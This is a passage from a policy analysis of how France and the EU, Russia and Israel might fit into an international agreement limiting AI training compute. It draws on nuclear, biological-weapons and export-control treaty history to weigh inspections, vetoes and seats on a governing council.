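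Artificial Analysis then replaced several of the tests with harder ones. On the new version, the finished model scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The gap grew from 20 points to 39 in a few weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that the October leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 59 on the new version, so the harder tests account for about 13 of the 19 extra points and Anthropic's newer model for the other six.

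The best Chinese models with published weights scored 32 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the new version, so Mistral is much closer to them than to the American leaders. Index points do not convert into months, so these scores cannot confirm or refute the estimate that the next developers are a couple of years behind.

Cyber ability matters more to a security agreement, and the test results are mixed. According to Tom's Hardware, the Mistral preview scored 82 per cent on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which declined some tasks, scored 0 and 1 per cent. Both American models beat Mistral on the other two cyber tests. They are probably more capable, but their developers have restricted what they will do. Anyone who downloads Mistral's weights can use them without the company's supervision, and no later agreement could recall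 the copies.

### Chips, electricity and money

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is plausible for that generation, together they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days. In March 2026 Mistral took out an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). At the same speed per chip, these would reach the ceiling in about 20 hours.

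Large 4 is very probably over that ceiling already. About 50 billion of its trillion parameters are active for each token, so training takes roughly 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At that rate the ceiling allows about 3.3 trillion tokens, but developers usually train models this size on more than ten trillion. If France joined on MIRI's terms, Mistral probably could not legally repeat the training run for its current model.

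The company runs a 40-megawatt site near Paris and is building a 23-megawatt one in Borlänge, Sweden. It wants 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*. A gigawatt would be about 3 per cent of the AI data-centre power that companies have disclosed for the United States by 2030.

Much of Mistral's funding is foreign. Samsung led a €3 billion round in September 2026, alongside the American investor PSG Equity and a European fund that the European Commission helped start. Nvidia and ASML, both existing investors, invested again, according to cash.ch's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein*. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* quotes Mensch as saying the round would give Mistral computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". He gave no figures and had an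 incentive to impress investors.

Other French projects are larger but less certain. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment pledges, including €30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. An Emirati fund, the French state bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral plan a campus south-east of Paris that could eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts of power.

France has the electricity for all this. Nuclear reactors generate about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 its net exports averaged about 10 gigawatts. Mistral wants France to reserve cheap nuclear power for European firms (Stan 2026, *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*). It argues that American firms would otherwise buy the power and resell it as AI services at far higher prices (Chang 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). If the French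 government agreed, more of the chips in France would belong to companies that the US government cannot regulate directly.

The United States would still control the supply of new chips. Microsoft has also promised to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). That gives Mistral another American partner it can't easily lose. Outside an agreement, France could keep training models of today's size with the chips it has, but it would struggle to reach the frontier quickly unless the United States kept selling it chips.

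### Autonomy and international rules

Macron has publicly called for international rules on AI for years. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US vice-president J. D. Vance criticised excessive regulation, and shortly afterwards Macron said AI needed rules to advance (tv3.lt, *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*). When he hosted the Paris Call in November 2026, he wrote, "We must act together" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026).

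Macron's government also wants to depend less on the United States. CzechCrunch reports that he told French authorities to use Mistral instead of American tools. After an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide in June, the conservative politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a technologically dependent nation could be disconnected overnight. France at first opposed the European Union's entry into the US-led Pax Silica, according to Brookings, but the Union joined in late June.

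The two aims conflicted over the EU's AI law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The next month, Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France eventually accepted the law, but the episode suggests France supports rules more readily when they do not slow Mistral down.

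Open weights create another conflict. Mistral signed the Paris Call and thereby promised to provide a way to interrupt its systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but it cannot switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded.

Independent testing and incident reports would be a fairly small burden for Mistral. A training ceiling would keep it well behind the American companies for as long as the agreement lasted, so any French president would find it much harder to sign an agreement that included one. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so his successor would probably have to decide.

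### What France's absence cost the nuclear treaty

France has stayed outside a superpower treaty before. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, early enough to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. Charles de Gaulle's government refused to sign because it thought the treaty disarmed nobody and confirmed the privileges of the two superpowers. But in June 1968 the French delegate told the UN General Assembly that France would behave exactly like the states that joined.

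French exports soon tested that promise. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and can supply material for bombs. It also sold Iraq a research reactor that ran on weapons-grade uranium. American pressure ended the South Korean sale in 1976, and France withdrew from the Pakistani one in 1978. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981.

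Signing the NPT would probably not have stopped France from making any of these deals. The treaty allows such exports if international inspectors can check the equipment. Iraq and South Korea were parties to it, and France had arranged inspections for the Pakistani plant. West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975 and the following month agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which had not joined.

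The Nuclear Suppliers Group changed French behaviour more. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan began meeting in London to agree on conditions for exports. An older exporters' committee admitted only parties to the NPT, which France had not joined, so including France required a separate group. Under the guidelines the group published in 1978, members must require inspections of exported equipment and should exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France had already announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no more exports of reprocessing plants.

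Joining the suppliers' group therefore did more to control France's exports than signing the treaty would have. But the group decides by consensus, and France was one of several members that resisted a stricter condition requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. The group adopted it only in 1992, a year after France changed its position. The group's guidelines also did not limit France's own weapons.

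France's absence mainly weakened the NPT's authority. For 24 years, governments that called the treaty a superpower bargain could point out that a Western nuclear power agreed with them. The damage is hard to measure, since well over a hundred states joined without waiting for France. After acceding in August 1992, France could still legally test nuclear weapons, and it carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

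This history is only partly reassuring for AI. France gave up little by acting as if the NPT bound it, because the treaty would have let it keep all its weapons, whereas a training ceiling would stop much of Mistral's work. A French promise to respect the ceiling would also give other states little assurance without inspectors in French data centres. France set a precedent for such inspections in 1981, when it opened some civilian nuclear sites to international inspectors, eleven years before it joined the treaty.

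France supplies open-weight models, but it is not a major supplier of AI chips or the machines that make them. Governments whose companies publish such models could agree on which abilities are too dangerous to release. China would belong in that group, and so would France, even if it stayed out of the main agreement.

### What the European Union could sign

The European Union can conclude treaties in its own name. It could join an AI agreement alone, which would bind its 27 members through EU law, or alongside them, in what is called a mixed agreement. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention alone but joined the Paris climate agreement with its members.

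Whether France must ratify an agreement itself or the European Union can do so on its behalf depends on which of them holds the relevant powers. The Union has power over trade policy and over international agreements that would affect its existing common rules, but each member state remains responsible for its own national security. France would therefore almost certainly have to ratify an agreement itself if it allowed inspectors into French defence laboratories.

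A mixed agreement needs a rule against counting Europe twice. Under the Paris Agreement, the Union casts as many votes as it has member states in the agreement, but only if none of them votes separately. Member states can also share a target. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 15 countries then in the Union promised to cut their joint emissions by 8 per cent. Germany took a 21 per cent cut, France only had to hold its emissions steady, and Portugal could increase its own by 27 per cent. The Union could divide a cap on total computing power in the same way, but it could not divide a ceiling on single training runs.

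The European Commission already has considerable power over Mistral. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Brookings reports that in July the Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by as much as €10 billion of European and national funds. The Commission could make inspections a condition of that support.

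The act does not let the Commission count chips or forbid a training run because of its size, so the Union would need a new law to limit training. The act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it excludes systems used only for defence or national security.

France could lose the vote on that law. If the EU treated the limit as a market rule, 15 governments representing 65 per cent of its population could adopt it. France has about 15 per cent of the population and would need at least three allies to block it. Foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity, so France would have good reason to insist that the limit is a security matter.

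### A French seat or a European one

For commercial AI, the European Union is a more useful party than France. Mistral is building in both France and Sweden, and a French commitment would not cover the Swedish site. An EU commitment would cover both, along with ASML's machines. If France received a permanent seat because of Mistral, South Korea would have at least as strong a claim to one, and Germany and Japan would probably ask too. The council would soon outgrow the small size that MIRI's researchers want.

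The best argument for a separate French seat is that the Commission cannot answer for what France's armed forces ministry does with Mistral's models, which the ministry can use under a framework agreement. A European representative would also need instructions that 27 governments could accept, possibly within days of a serious incident. The French government would also remember that the Union ended up in Pax Silica, an arrangement France had at first opposed.

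The defence argument means that France must bind itself, but not that it needs a permanent vote on how the limit works. If the agreement covered only commercial training, France could ratify it alongside the European Union and leave the council seat to a European representative, with French officials in the delegation. The governments could authorise that representative in advance to act in an emergency. If negotiators extended the limits to military systems, France would need its own seat, because the Commission could not speak for the French armed forces.

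## Russia: a state that can obstruct without leading in AI

Russia's best-known AI models come from the state-controlled bank Sber and the search company Yandex. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which it had trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, of which about 36 billion are active for each token. Earlier that year, Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro by starting from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and training them further. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch, but it makes the developer dependent on what Chinese companies choose to publish.

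Vladimir Putin, by contrast, told reporters in November 2026 that Russia had "global advantages" in AI, according to ПРАЙМ's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian state news agency report. He pointed to Russian companies that work in many countries, but gave no figures. Москва 24's *Путин* (2026) reports that he also said Russia has the electricity for AI, along with world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal. The electricity is a real advantage, but Russia has few chips to power with it.

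### How few chips Russia has

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying it. Russian factories cannot replace those chips. Mikron, the country's largest chipmaker, makes its most advanced chips with a type of process that leading manufacturers introduced around 2005.

Russia's fastest publicly listed supercomputer, Yandex's Chervonenkis, dates from 2021 and has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. Smugglers have probably brought more computing power than this into Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 9,000.

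Epoch AI's figures for China allow a rough estimate of Russia's share of world AI compute. If 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents were a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, China had about two million, and if that was a tenth of the world total, the world had about 20 million. The Indian shipments and the Yandex machine together come to fewer than 10,000, or about 0.05 per cent of the world total. Russia almost certainly has unreported chips, but it would have needed 200,000 H100 equivalents to reach 1 per cent.

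Ten thousand such chips are still enough to violate a strict agreement, and Sber has probably passed the training-compute ceiling in MIRI's draft. That ceiling would limit a model of GigaChat Ultra's size to about 4.6 trillion training tokens. But the same ten thousand chips would need four years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025.

Russia is also short of money. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and sanctions bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West.

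### What it could do anyway

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members votes against. If Russia, a permanent member, vetoed sanctions, members of an AI agreement could still impose their own, as in MIRI's draft, but banks and ports in other countries would have no duty to cooperate.

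Russia could also host a banned project and rely on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack on it. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, while China has just over 600, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Further sanctions would affect Russia less than most countries because it is already under so many. These conditions might attract a foreign developer that wanted to escape the limit, though it would have to bring its own chips. A site with 10,000 chips would use around 15 megawatts, which a Russian power company could easily supply.

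Russia could get an advanced model more quickly by stealing its weights than by training one. Its foreign intelligence service has broken into well-defended American companies. In 2020 it hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software that about 18,000 customers installed, and from November 2023 it broke into Microsoft's systems and gained access to some of the company's source code. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in a little over two hours, although a careful thief would go more slowly to avoid notice. Two servers of the kind that reached Russia from India could then run the model.

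A training ceiling would not stop Russia from stealing model weights, because a thief doesn't need to train anything, so members would also have to agree on how to guard the weights. Russia could also buy weights from an insider or from a company willing to sell. It can already download the best Chinese open-weight models for free, so theft is worth the risk only for models that are clearly better than those.

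Helping others get around chip controls looks like the smallest of these dangers for now. Russian importers are practiced at routing restricted goods through third countries and could do the same for North Korea or Iran, but Russia is so short of AI chips that it would probably keep most of what it obtained. Much of its restricted trade also passes through mainland China and Hong Kong, so China could make Russian cheating considerably harder by enforcing an agreement at its own borders, even if it could not persuade Russia to sign.

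### The secret programme inside the biological weapons treaty

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

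Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which did military research under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme kept growing after the convention took effect in March 1975, until it employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. American suspicions were correct, but the United States could not prove them from outside the Soviet Union, and no government took a complaint against the Soviet Union to the Security Council.

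Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute and fled to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That September Russia agreed to let the two countries visit non-military sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreign experts never got into the military laboratories.

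The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for its first 14 years before anyone outside the country could prove it. An AI agreement without inspections would invite similar violations. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but inspectors would still need access to military sites, which Russia refused in the 1990s. The United States also obstructed a better convention in 2001, when it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections.

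### The blocked list in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) that need an export licence. Russia is a founding member, but China has never joined. Each member enforces the lists through its own law, and any change to them requires consensus.

This worked fairly well until 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation was still present while members discussed controls on the technologies that sanctions were meant to keep from Russia. Western governments say Russia then blocked most proposed additions to the control lists, including quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The discussions are confidential, so the public account comes mainly from those governments, but the lists did change very little.

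The other members bypassed the deadlock without expelling Russia. They began putting the technical wording, much of which they had already worked out, into national law. Spain did so in 2023, followed by France, Britain and Canada in 2024. Several of them chose the same threshold of 34 qubits for quantum computers, which strongly suggests that they coordinated. In September 2024 the United States adopted similar controls and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them. The European Union added the blocked items to its common control list in November 2025.

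Russia's obstruction therefore delayed the controls by one to three years and made them less uniform. Exporters had to compare national lists, and companies in countries that had not yet acted could keep selling. These effects are tolerable for export controls, but they would not be for a training limit that has to be tightened every year, since members might be two or three reductions behind before they found a way around the veto.

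### How one vote ended the North Korea panel

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons in 2006, with Russia's support. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to check whether countries were applying the sanctions. The panel traced ships, companies and bank accounts, and reported its findings to the Council. Its mandate lasted about a year, so the Council had to vote every spring to renew it.

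By early 2024 the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was sending weapons to Russia for the war in Ukraine. Russia asked the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves, and other members refused. Russia then vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March, with 13 of the 15 members voting in favour and China abstaining. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

The sanctions survived because they have no expiry date. Ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel ended under the same veto rule because its mandate expired unless it was renewed. An AI agreement should therefore give its inspectors a mandate that lasts until a majority votes to end it.

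In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish evidence as the old panel did, but it has no UN mandate, so governments that dislike its findings can more easily dismiss them as one camp's view.

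### Moscow's position on AI rules

Putin said on 1 October 2026 that the world needed to work out, in good time, rules for using AI, RT's *Путин* (2026) reports. But Russia has been less supportive in UN votes on weapons. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which passed with 159 votes in favour.

Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that no new treaty is needed. They want discussion to stay in an expert group in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That group decides by consensus, so Russia can block any text it opposes.

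On civilian AI, Russia works more willingly through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN, respect for national sovereignty and better access for developing countries. Russia has also promoted a network of AI associations from BRICS and other countries, and it is a founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. According to KP.RU's *Путин прокомментировал конкурентные преимущества России в области ИИ*, Putin calls Russia a "good partner" for the many countries that want to develop AI. He has also ordered his government to gather scientific data for training "sovereign" models, and none of this amounts to support for a limit on training.

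### Whether Trump, Xi and Putin discussed AI

The Russian, Chinese and American presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about an hour and a half, and they probably discussed AI. The best evidence is Putin's account afterwards, quoted in ПРАЙМ's *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026). He said that they had talked about AI's opportunities and threats, and that "on the whole everyone agreed" that some uses needed attention for security reasons. The agency's headline describes this as an agreement on the safe use of AI, which goes well beyond what he said.

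The Chinese account supports him in part. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Putin offered to work with the other two on international AI governance. It reports no reply on AI from Xi or Trump, and the joint declaration leaves the subject out. According to Ведомости's *О чем говорили Путин, Си и Трамп на встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), Putin proposed in his opening remarks to discuss trade, food, energy and regional conflicts. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, but he was describing a conversation between the two of them.

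A week later Putin said that broad international cooperation on AI was discussed at the APEC summit, according to ПРАЙМ's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026). His remark was about a meeting of 21 economies, so it adds little to what is known about the three-way talks.

Russia can thus claim to have been consulted, but the declaration binds no one. Putin himself said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, The Korea Times reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials from the three countries would stay in touch, so they could discuss AI again. The meeting was still valuable to Putin. *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) describes it as a chance for him to signal that he leads a superpower on a par with the other two. Such recognition may be one of the smaller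 concessions that Washington and Beijing could offer him for joining an AI agreement.

### A member without a veto

The argument for including Russia is that it could do a lot of damage to an agreement it hadn't joined. If it joined, inspectors would have a right to enter Russian data centres, and foreign companies could no longer move there to escape the rules. Russia has accepted intrusive inspections when it received the same rights in return. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

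But Russia, or the Soviet Union before it, was already a member in all three of the cases above. Joining the biological weapons convention did not stop the Soviet programme. In the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Security Council, membership allowed Russia to obstruct. Russian membership is worth having if it brings inspectors into Russia, but it can do harm if it also gives Russia a veto. A signature alone does not guarantee much either, as Russia showed when it withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023.

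Russia already accepts duties without a veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds majority. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to that council for the first time, but it remained a party to the treaty with all the same duties. This is a limited precedent for an AI agreement, because Russia joined the convention in 1997, when it could expect a seat, and Britain has since accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

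Russia should therefore be a party to an agreement limiting AI training, with the same inspections as everyone else and an ordinary vote in the full membership, but it should not sit on any body that decides by consensus. If Russia refused those terms, the others could start without it, provided they kept chips from reaching it.

If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, a training run that would now take ten thousand chips four years would take the same chips under two months in three years' time. Members would therefore need inspectors in Russia before the chips already there were enough for such a run.

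## Israel: a state that keeps its capabilities undeclared

Israel would probably find the inspections in an AI agreement harder to accept than the limit on training. Its government says it does not aim to build the largest models. According to the National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (2026), the strategy it adopted in August is to bring AI into health care, education and public services before other countries do.

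### Chip designers, soldiers and few chips

American companies design some of their most important AI hardware in Israel. Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, and its engineers there design the networking chips that let thousands of processors work on one training run. Amazon's Annapurna Labs, which also began in Israel, designs the processors that Amazon offers as an alternative to Nvidia's. These teams would be hard to replace, but their employers are American and TSMC manufactures what they design. The US government could therefore control their products even if Israel did not sign the agreement.

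Israel also has researchers who could work on frontier AI. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, opened offices in California and Tel Aviv. Israel is also a leader in computer security. According to the AI Directorate, seven of the world's ten largest cyber companies have research centres there. An agreement would need such expertise to protect model weights from theft.

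So far Israel has little computing power of its own. The strategy sets a target of at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, beginning with 5,000. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the first 5,000 would take just over two days to reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement and about three years to match the largest training run of 2025. All 100,000 could match that run in about two months.

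Those chips may never arrive. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reports that the plan has no itemised budget. An earlier proposal had set aside 18 billion shekels for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. In August, Globes reported that officials were still debating whether Israel needed its own language model. By November, the country's targets included a "sovereign foundation model" and 2 gigawatts of energy infrastructure, according to the directorate's head, Erez Askal, in JNS's *Israel’s national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026). A hundred thousand chips would use roughly a tenth of that power, so either most of the energy is for other things or the government hopes to buy many more chips.

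The armed forces are ahead of the civilian government in using AI. During the war in Gaza they used software to suggest targets, and in March 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. That September, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after learning from The Guardian's reporting that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of phone calls on the company's servers in Europe.

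Israel has joined both the US-led supply-chain pact and the smaller San Francisco Declaration, but Washington has not always treated it as one of its closest technology partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies, but not Israel, buy American AI chips almost without limit. Trump withdrew the rule four months later.

### What an inspector might see

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but outside experts estimate it has about 90 warheads. It has never joined the NPT. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, so the convention's inspectors have no right to enter its chemical plants. Israel does let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq, which shows that it can accept inspectors at one site while keeping them out of another.

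Inspecting Israel's computers could expose information about its nuclear weapons programme, which it has kept officially secret for half a century. In March 1969 the Pentagon had intelligence that Israel was seeking high-speed computers for the programme, according to Burr and Cohen (2014), who edited a collection of declassified American documents. Nuclear powers still simulate weapons on supercomputers, so if inspectors asked what the defence ministry's chips had been calculating, a truthful answer might reveal the programme. Other machines may hold intelligence files or the software that selects targets.

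### The visits to Dimona

In the 1960s, the United States tried to find out what Israel was doing at Dimona, a nuclear complex in the Negev desert that France had helped to build. The complex had a large reactor and, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, a hidden six-storey underground plant that could extract plutonium for weapons. American intelligence discovered the project in late 1960. A report that December correctly identified the plutonium plant, but *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) notes that later assessments treated the matter as unsettled.

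In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned Israel that a lack of reliable information about Dimona could seriously jeopardise American support. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol reluctantly agreed to regular visits, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. He did not agree to Kennedy's demand for two a year.

Israel set the terms of the American visits to Dimona. Before the January 1965 visit, the Americans asked for two full days, access to all operating records, independent measurements and a check on where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol refused, saying the scientists were invited guests, not inspectors. The team got one day and concluded that nothing they saw suggested an early weapons programme. Nine American teams visited between 1961 and 1969, and none learned of the underground plant, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States,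 and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020).

American officials had reason to expect this, because in 1963 Algie Wells of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that visits without the relevant internal records could not rule out military use. A visitor to a data centre likewise cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need the operating records, along with import figures to check whether some chips are in another building.

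### Why Washington's word did not satisfy the neighbours

Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted to tell the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful. Kennedy's reasoning, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, was that calming fears about Dimona would make other countries in the region less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Eshkol objected because he thought Egypt's uncertainty helped deter an attack. Johnson replied that uncertainty might instead drive Nasser to build up his forces or strike first. Eshkol gave way in June 1964, but no known document shows that Johnson sent Nasser the message.

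If he did, the message was wrong. Johnson would have told Egypt in good faith that Dimona was peaceful while Israel was finishing the plutonium plant. A state that accepts another government's assurance depends on both that government's honesty and its ability to detect deception, and in this case the United States missed the deception.

By 1969 Israel was no longer deceiving American officials about its nuclear program. It had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but the two governments disagreed about what "introduce" meant. The Pentagon's negotiator, Paul Warnke, said that a country introduced nuclear weapons when it had all the parts of one. Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that it did so only when it tested one or publicly acknowledged having one. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it banned states from "deploying" a dangerous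 system without saying whether they could train and store one.

Several senior officials wanted to delay the delivery of Phantom fighter jets until Israel gave firmer promises. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard wrote that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". President Richard Nixon overruled them. On 26 September 1969 he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone, and neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or declare nuclear weapons, and that Nixon stopped pressing her, according to the National Security Archive (2006). The visits to Dimona ended. In February 1970 Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the NPT.

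This arrangement suited the two governments, but it gave other states nothing to rely on. Egypt could not read the terms, check whether Israel was keeping them or complain if it broke them. Nixon's advisers anticipated the problem. Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes* quotes their warning that "the Arabs will assume that we could have stopped Israel".

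Most Arab states had already signed the NPT by then. Egypt signed in 1968 but did not ratify until 1981, and it has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Israel's position outside the NPT. In 1995 Arab governments accepted the NPT's indefinite extension alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 NPT review conference ended without an agreed text because of a dispute over how to pursue that goal. Israel's undeclared programme has thus complicated global nuclear diplomacy for decades, even though Israel is not a party to the NPT.

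### Three campaigns against nuclear programmes

Israel has also used force to stop other states from building nuclear weapons. It calls this the Begin doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981.

Supporters of that strike argue that it may have kept Iraq from having a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) reports that Saddam Hussein started a secret, well-funded weapons programme three months after the attack, and quotes the political scientist Richard Betts as saying there is "no evidence" that the strike delayed Iraq.

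Betts probably goes too far. Using new Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb anyway. Nobody can know how far it would have got with an intact reactor and less determination. The strike clearly did deprive outsiders of their view of the programme, because the IAEA inspected Osirak but not what replaced it.

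Syria is the best case for using force against a nuclear program. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Chellaney (2025) writes in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them, but Syria is not known to have built another reactor. Because civil war broke out in 2011, it is hard to say how much of the delay the strike caused.

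Iran had a much larger programme. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, the United States joined nine days later, and together they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known uranium enrichment plants. In July, the Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years. The two countries attacked again in February 2026 and began a war that has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*.

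Neither side can show how long the delay will be. The IAEA has not inspected any of the seven sites bombed in June 2025. According to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026), its director said a year later that inspections were "going to happen", but none had taken place by November. The agency has no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Before the first attack, that stockpile included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran says inspectors cannot return until the security consequences of the attacks are addressed, and one of its senior clerical bodies wants to consider leaving the NPT, Lebanon24 reports.

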